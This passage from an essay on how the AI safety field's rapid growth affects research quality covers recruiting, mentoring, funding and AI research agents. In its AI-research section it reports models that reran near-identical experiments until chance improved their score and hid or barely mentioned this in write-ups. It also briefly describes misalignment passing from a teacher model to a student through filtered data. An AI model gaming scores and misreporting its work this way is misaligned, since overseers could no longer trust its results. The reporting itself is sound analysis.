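Most of these complaints are about a closed community, and recruiting from outside it would help. Ford and the critics of growth therefore want partly opposite things, since an easy way to protect a field from dilution is to admit only people its members already know. The complaint about interpretability trainees is different because it concerns newcomers who enter through the field's own programmes and learn only what those programmes teach. Growth of that kind brings in little outside knowledge.

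Some readers of Transformer thought the criticism was several years out of date. One pointed out that field-builders now deliberately recruit outsiders, and that BlueDot pays for LinkedIn advertisements. Another said that most MATS participants publish at a main conference. The same reader said that a £15 million British government grant programme, intended partly to involve academics, had found twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford.

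*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) also provides some direct evidence of disagreement. It reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to those views than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. The interviews can't show whether the field was more divided when it was smaller, but they make it hard to believe that growth had already made opinions uniform.

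Supporters of growth argue that a thousand people can cover more research agendas than fifty did, and one of Ford's readers called the present variety "truly astounding". Silva and Oduro's figures allow a rough check. Two papers picked at random from their 2,182 safety papers have about a 20% chance of sharing a main topic, compared with about a third for the 34 papers from 2020. If the papers were spread evenly over the 19 topics, the chance would be about 5%. Research has therefore probably become more varied, though it is still concentrated in a few topics. This doesn't settle Habryka's complaint, which was partly that new agendas had become rare, because the topics are broad and people working on different topics can share the same assumptions.

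### How researchers check each other's work

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment needs stricter standards than the rest of machine learning because its researchers have to show that something will not happen. A high average score is poor evidence of that. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Three thousand tests without a failure therefore give a limit of about one in a thousand, so a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

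Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Its four levels of disclosure let researchers have results checked even when they are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. The code is meant to make safety claims easier for outsiders to inspect and dispute, not to certify that a model is safe.

In a pilot study, Navaie looked for five good practices in ten alignment papers. Nine papers discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Navaie was the only rater, and with so few papers, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field concerned with catastrophic failures. Growth should make checking easier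 because more people could do it. But funders would have to pay for it, and they tend to reward new results, as Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob suggests.

Much alignment research appears first on LessWrong or its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where moderators do part of a journal editor's job. Since 2023, LessWrong has held newcomers to a higher standard than established members. Its moderators tell new users that a first post is something like a job application, and they list rejected posts on a public page. The Alignment Forum is stricter still, and doesn't admit people just because they work on alignment professionally. According to Ford, applicants must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong.

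This is roughly how Kidd hoped the field could absorb many beginners without being overwhelmed by their early work. It also makes the field harder to enter for the people Ford wants in it. Krueger has said that some established academics have a very low opinion of LessWrong, and they are unlikely to write there for months to gain access to a second forum.

Text written by language models has added to the moderators' work. Under its 2025 policy, LessWrong asked people who wrote with AI help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to verify everything and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In 2026 LessWrong admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones. Authors can now put AI-written text in marked blocks, which the site's automatic detector ignores.

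The EA Forum (2026) first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI-written text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum began labelling posts automatically with the help of detection software. Both forums would have needed such rules even if the field had recruited no new researchers, because AI lets each person produce far more text.

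### Growth, better models and employers

Better models are probably the main reason for the move towards experiments. In one Anthropic fellows project, researchers generated sequences of numbers with a "teacher" model that preferred owls, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, but only if both models had started from the same base model. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers strictly filtered the data. Almost nobody could have run this experiment in 2020. Once suitable models existed, a field of any size would have started experimenting on them.

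Employers also influence which experiments people choose. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a group of mentors whose projects mostly concern scalable oversight, control, interpretability, adversarial robustness and security. Most fellows work on something that fits into a mentor's continuing research. Research on these topics is reasonable, and a company can also apply it to its own products. Growth adds to this influence mainly because so many of the new jobs and mentors are at companies.

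Companies also influence what everyone else gets to read. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If so, published papers make company researchers look more cautious and more alike than they are.

The main funders of technical safety also turned towards applied research and evaluations, according to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a 2024 explanation of a grant to a programme for less conventional approaches. That change would have reduced the share of theory even without growth, but growth may have encouraged it by pushing funders towards results they can count.

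Researchers could separate these causes by comparing topics within the same year. In 2025, everyone had access to roughly the same public models, but red-teaming had gained hundreds of papers since 2020 and agent foundations hardly any. If growth itself damages research, the damage should be worst in the topics that grew most. Any differences between topics that predate the expansion would complicate the comparison, so researchers would have to follow each topic over several years.

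### How someone could measure quality

The closest thing to a record of quality over time is MATS mentors' ratings of their fellows, which stayed about level over four cohorts. These ratings measure people rather than research, and an average can hide changes at the extremes, which matter most. One person who took part in two cohorts several years apart thought the earlier one had more very impressive people and also more very incompetent ones.

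An invented example shows why that could be important. Suppose an early cohort has 30 people with an average ability of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and a later one has 120 people with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If ability follows a normal distribution, we would expect about two people above 9 in the early cohort and fewer than one in the later cohort. The later cohort would therefore do worse in a search for one excellent idea, even though it is larger and better on average.

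A proper study would start with a random sample of about 100 pieces of alignment research from each year since 2020, including forum posts and company reports. An editor would summarise each piece without dates, authors or the names of models, so that judges couldn't easily tell when it was written. Three judges from rival schools of thought would then score each summary for soundness and importance. The study should publish their scores separately, because Wentworth and Hubinger might rank the same work in opposite orders.

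If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, samples of this size could detect a difference of about 0.6 points between two years. Judging six years of research would take 1,800 hours at an hour per judgement, or nearly one person's working year. A random sample would contain very few outstanding pieces, so the judges would also need to compare the work that experts nominated as the best from each year.

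The study could also test the critics' explanations by recording how long each author had been in the field. If average scores fell only because newcomers wrote weaker papers, while experienced researchers published as much as before and at the same quality, the field would have become diluted without losing good work. If experienced researchers' own work became worse or scarcer, especially among those who supervised many newcomers, Habryka's more serious charge would have some support.

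## Choosing how fast and whom to recruit

Funders and training programmes can't wait for such a study, because some of them choose a new intake every few months. Each time, they decide how widely to advertise, whom to admit, what to train people for and how many newcomers to give each mentor.

### Broad outreach or selective recruitment

One commenter advised organisers of university effective altruism groups against turning their groups towards AI safety, as they were considering doing. Anthropic and Redwood had recently received about 100 applicants for each technical post, and the commenter expected fewer than 1% of a group's members to get jobs in the field. The commenter also said that organisers spend much of their time on club tasks that teach nobody anything, and wanted them to help build courses and workshops that many universities could share.

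Another organiser replied that the two employers' advertisements had listed hardly any firm requirements, so a low offer rate didn't show how good a candidate had to be. General AI clubs do well at many universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The organiser's group at Georgia Tech, started a year earlier, had more than 35 people on its AI safety course.

Firm requirements would reduce the number of hopeless applications, but they would also put off some good people. A third commenter could immediately name three leaders in AI safety who had not completed an undergraduate degree. A test of ability avoids this problem. Andy Jones of Anthropic had suggested that engineers consider whether they could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library. Engineers can judge this themselves without taking up a senior researcher's time, but the test would not help theorists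 assess their own ability.

MATS at first recruited fairly selectively, mainly through word of mouth, AI safety job boards and discussion groups, and its application form asked difficult questions about the subject. For summer 2023 it also advertised on Twitter and on a popular YouTube channel. MATS expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but early on, not many applicants had come from those sources.

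A field can also use broad and selective programmes as successive stages. SPAR works remotely, accepts part-time participants and pays no stipend, so it was able to admit about 300 people to one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant achieves much less in research than the average MATS participant, and he has suggested tracking participants of several programmes over time to check. Even if he is right, a cheap first stage lets a selective programme judge applicants by a finished project, which is better evidence than an application form. As the screening arithmetic showed, wide advertising is worthwhile when a second test catches the first one's mistakes, and a finished project is a fairly good second test.

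### Juniors or experienced people

Nearly everyone in the dispute wants recruits with more experience. Wentworth wants physicists, Aschenbrenner wanted leading machine learning researchers, and employers want people who can manage others. Yet the training programmes mostly train beginners. In 2023 about a tenth of MATS's participants were postdocs. MATS wanted more, but its advertising relied on the rest of the AI safety community to reach them, and it admitted that this outreach didn't seem to be happening.

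Beginners are easier to recruit because they give up less. A stipend that works for a student may not work for someone with a mortgage and a laboratory to run. What mentors offer also doesn't always suit experienced people. One prospective applicant to MATS, who was new to AI but not early in their career, wanted to spend the programme thinking and writing about intelligence until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the applicant was unsure whether to apply.

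People also disagree about which qualities to look for in recruits of any age. Kidd says that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, and he approves. His critic has little hope for recruits who don't care deeply about the risk of human extinction. A MATS mentor prefers people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and treats concern about extinction as only a rough sign of that desire. Selectors will struggle to see either quality in a 22-year-old who knows what they hope to hear, whereas an experienced scientist at least has a record of the problems they worked on when free to choose.

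### Training for existing jobs or for neglected work

MATS has said that it aims to meet the needs of safety teams. One commenter thought this was the wrong goal for anyone who doubts that the field is heading in the right direction. The commenter imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Interpretability would have almost all the jobs, money and concrete ideas for further work, and nearly everyone would call it the most promising approach because they would be working on it. A programme that trained people for the available jobs would send one person into agent foundations for every thousand it sent into interpretability, so the imbalance would never correct itself.

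The commenter thought a field could get into this position much as Bob kept his funding in Wentworth's story. Quick, visible results attract money and people, who then produce more of the same kind of results.

The effect of the imbalance depends on λ in the formula for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a subject's output grows with the square root of the number of people in it, and the amount one more person adds shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. The next theorist would then add about 32 times as much to theory as the next interpretability researcher would add to interpretability, so the next recruit should go into interpretability only if that subject is more than about 32 times as valuable. If λ is 1, people never duplicate each other's work and the imbalance doesn't matter. The calculation assumes that the recruit would be equally good at both subjects, which is often false.

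The argument for training people for existing jobs is that they need an income. A programme that prepares 50 people for posts nobody is funding may produce a small glut like the one in physics in 1971. The commenter accepted that most of the problem could be solved only by changing what funders pay for, and that MATS had its own funding to protect. But MATS has more influence over funders than most organisations, and the commenter wanted it to argue for the work MATS thought most important. Someone from MATS responded by posting requests for proposals on Manifund, a site where selected people give away donors' money.

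The commenter also doubted that anyone had the job of working out what the whole field should look like. Such a person would need an excellent understanding of alignment, wide respect and plenty of time. Without one, many organisations decide separately but use the same few measures of success, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A modest remedy would be to reserve some places for neglected subjects and promise two or three years of funding to the people who take them. Without that promise, most of those trainees would have to move to popular subjects when the programme ended.

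### Habryka's rule of thumb

Funders can use Habryka's distinction between good and harmful recruiting as a rule of thumb. He considered recruiting good when it sends people to places that reward helping others understand AI accurately, and harmful when it sends them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He called this the best short version of a longer judgement. He was fairly confident about the two groups as a whole, though he thought individual people or organisations could be exceptions.

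Under this rule, some apparent successes count as failures. Kidd regards an alumnus on Anthropic's safety team as a good result. But when another commenter said that newcomers struggle to advance their careers, Habryka replied that if recent recruiting had sent few people to the AI companies, that was a point in its favour. He also thinks harmful recruiting undoes the benefits of good recruiting, presumably because the movement's public record of concern counts for less if its recruits mainly end up building AI.

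A funder can apply the rule in advance without having to decide which research is good, which helps because the field's members disagree so much about quality. But incentives change after people have moved. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, and that is losing allies who helped create it now that it has become a public company worth over $1 trillion. Someone who followed the rule in 2021 might have seen nothing wrong with sending people there. Non-profits and government offices also reward people for gaining influence, so the rule doesn't simply separate companies from other organizations.

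It also does not address what happens if safety-minded people stay away. If companies will build powerful AI anyway, a careful person may do more good in a badly placed job than outside. Anyone who rejects the rule for this reason needs to believe that employees can resist or change their employer's incentives.

### How much time is left

Kidd thinks the right pace depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. In 2023 MATS said that for about a year it had been trying to get as many people working in parallel as it prudently could with the mentors and talent available. It accepted that rapid growth carried the risks its critics described, so it would have favoured more careful serial research if there were more time.

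This is consistent with Soares's model. When too little time remains for the longest sequence of steps, extra money can buy only work that can be divided among people. When there is enough time, the people working through the long sequences matter most, and a crowd may get in their way. Wentworth would object that the divisible work isn't enough. If so, a short deadline is a reason to slow AI down, because recruiting at any pace would fail.

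Nobody knows how much time is left, so a funder has to choose one pace for several possible futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field can train 100 people at once or 20 a year for five years. Training takes a year either way, but people who train in the rush do only three quarters as much useful work for the rest of their careers. The useful research, in years of fully effective work, would be:

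| | Dangerous AI in 5 years | Dangerous AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at once | 300 | 1,425 |
| 20 people a year | 200 | 1,700 |

The rush gains 100 years of research in the first case and loses 275 in the second, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a five-year deadline is above 73%. However, a year of research may be worth more when the field has had little time to do any. If it is worth three times as much in the five-year case, the threshold falls to 48%. People who agree about the harm from hurried training can therefore reasonably choose different speeds if they disagree about timelines or how quickly research loses value.

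Bergal thinks short AI timelines count somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as school pupils, but much less against most other recruiting.

### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Money may soon limit the pace of growth less. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the shares that the co-founders had pledged to charity at about $38 billion. At November's IPO price, those shares were worth $112 billion. According to KSL, the company also matches its employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the valuation Anthropic reached on listing.

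Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. But even a tenth of the founders' $112 billion, spread over ten years, would give AI safety about $1.1 billion a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away about $140 million in 2025.

Even after tripling in size, that team had only three people investigating grants. Its grants had grown from $40 million the year before, and its staff had seen no fall in what each dollar achieved. This suggests that it had been turning down good projects for lack of time to assess them. At the same rate, 24 investigators could handle $1.1 billion, and hiring that many doesn't seem hard. It is much less certain that there would be eight times as many good projects, and professional grantmakers are cautious. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy,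 told KSL that spending charitable money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

The field has had a sudden rise in funding before. One commenter recalled that the charitable fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety. People left their jobs to start organisations. A few months later the money was gone, and more people were competing for the original amount of funding. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made decisions they would regret, but stressed that Anthropic is not FTX. Even so, Anthropic's share price can fall. Donors could reduce the danger by selling shares before they promise grants, and by funding fewer people for several years instead of more people for one.

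Another worry is that the money will tilt the field towards Anthropic's view of safety. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. One commenter expected donors from Anthropic to assume that alignment is solvable within a few years given enough talent and money, and that researchers learn how to solve it partly by building more capable systems. Such donors would fund technical research in or alongside the companies and give very little to people campaigning to stop AI development. Newcomers would then train for the technical jobs, even if nobody had told them what to think.

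An essay on the expected donations agreed that most of the money would go to technical work, but still supported funding alignment research. It called for individual donors to pay for lobbying and advocacy, which the largest foundations can't easily support for legal reasons. More than half of the charitable money for AI safety already came from the foundation behind Coefficient Giving. Thousands of new donors could make the field less dependent on a single set of opinions, but only if they take advice from different people, and perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assess AI safety grants.

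The tilt matters most for organisations that test or criticise Anthropic. They could limit the share of their income that comes from the company's staff and shareholders, as some newspapers limit their dependence on any one advertiser. A university theory group has less reason to refuse the money.

### AI systems as research workers

All these choices assume that people will do the research. Bergal's readers disagreed about whether newcomers would fall behind AI systems or become useful sooner with help from AI. Experiments from October 2026 support both sides, because AI did well at some parts of research and badly at others.

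In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it on a single processor and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing. They also gave the tasks to 24 human experts under the same rules and kept the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

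Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results was improving much more slowly. If that pace continued, efficiency would rise sixteenfold during a newcomer's first year of training. The stipend and computing for one autumn fellow at MATS cost about $30,000, enough for roughly a hundred of these runs.

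Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI that had a very different result. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid this or barely mentioned it. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its results.

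The difference probably comes from what each test required. In TasteVal, the problem was fixed and the model immediately received a score showing whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no truly new component in any model's submission, but the human experts didn't produce one either.

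Another test found little evidence that models can judge which experiments are worth running. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers. Model auditors considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. But the study did not show that the proposers' first choices were better than the experiments they had written down first. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on early evidence from two case studies. It points out that the benchmarks on which agents have made progress cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

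TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an alignment experiment in which Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full potential, human researchers had scored 0.23 after a week. The copies reached 0.97 in five more days. The benefit disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on a model it sells.

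If AI systems do best on work that can be scored, they will add most to the kind of work that Wentworth says the field already overproduces. People who mainly carry out other people's experiments would become less valuable, and those who can pick a good problem or spot a spurious result would become more so. Kidd similarly thinks mentors may start to look for strategic understanding again as AI replaces researchers whose strength is running experiments. But many people learn judgement by running experiments for several years, so programmes might have to teach it more directly, for example by having newcomers check AI-written results for the tricks that Owen and Bye found. Recruits for policy and communication face less of this competition, and the reader who doubted that newcomers could catch up agreed.

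### A funder with 20 mentors

Suppose a funder has $3 million a year and 20 mentors (all numbers here are invented). Each mentor supervises two fellows, and each fellow costs $50,000, so the programme spends $2 million and has $1 million left. At this ratio, 30% of fellows go on to do good alignment work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The funder could spend the extra million on 20 more fellows every year, which would give each mentor three fellows. Or it could spend $100,000 preparing each new mentor, for instance by paying for time away from another job. It would add five mentors in the first year and five in the second, and spend the rest of the money on fellows. By the third year it would have 30 mentors and 60 fellows, which is as many fellows as in the first option but with two per mentor.

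| Over three years | Larger intake | More mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows trained | 180 | 160 |
| Successes if crowding cuts the rate to 28% | 50 | 48 |
| Successes if crowding cuts the rate to 25% | 45 | 48 |
| Successes if crowding cuts the rate to 20% | 36 | 48 |

The larger intake produces more successes only if a third fellow per mentor lowers the success rate by less than about three percentage points. But the new mentors may be worse than the old ones. If their fellows succeed only 20% of the time, the second plan produces 44 successes, and the larger intake produces more as long as its success rate stays above 24%.

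A programme would find it hard to measure the effect of crowding directly, because reliably detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 fellows in each group, far more than any programme trains in a year. It could learn something sooner by randomly assigning each mentor two or three fellows, then comparing how much mentoring time each fellow gets and how independent reviewers rate the projects.

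The funder could also spend the million on AI systems, which would buy about 3,500 runs at TasteVal's prices. If each run takes an hour to check and only the 20 mentors can do it, each mentor loses more than four working weeks a year, so the mentors' time limits this plan too.

Without better information, the funder should probably pay for more mentors. If crowding is harmless, that choice produces six fewer successes over three years, or ten fewer if the new mentors are poor. If crowding is severe, it produces twelve more, or eight more with poor mentors. The answer would change if good candidates for mentoring were unavailable, or if dangerous AI were so close that only the first year counted and the new mentors needed most of that year to prepare. It would also change if typical fellows contributed so little that even two of them reduced a mentor's research by more than they ever produced.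 In that case the funder should spend the extra million on something other than training.
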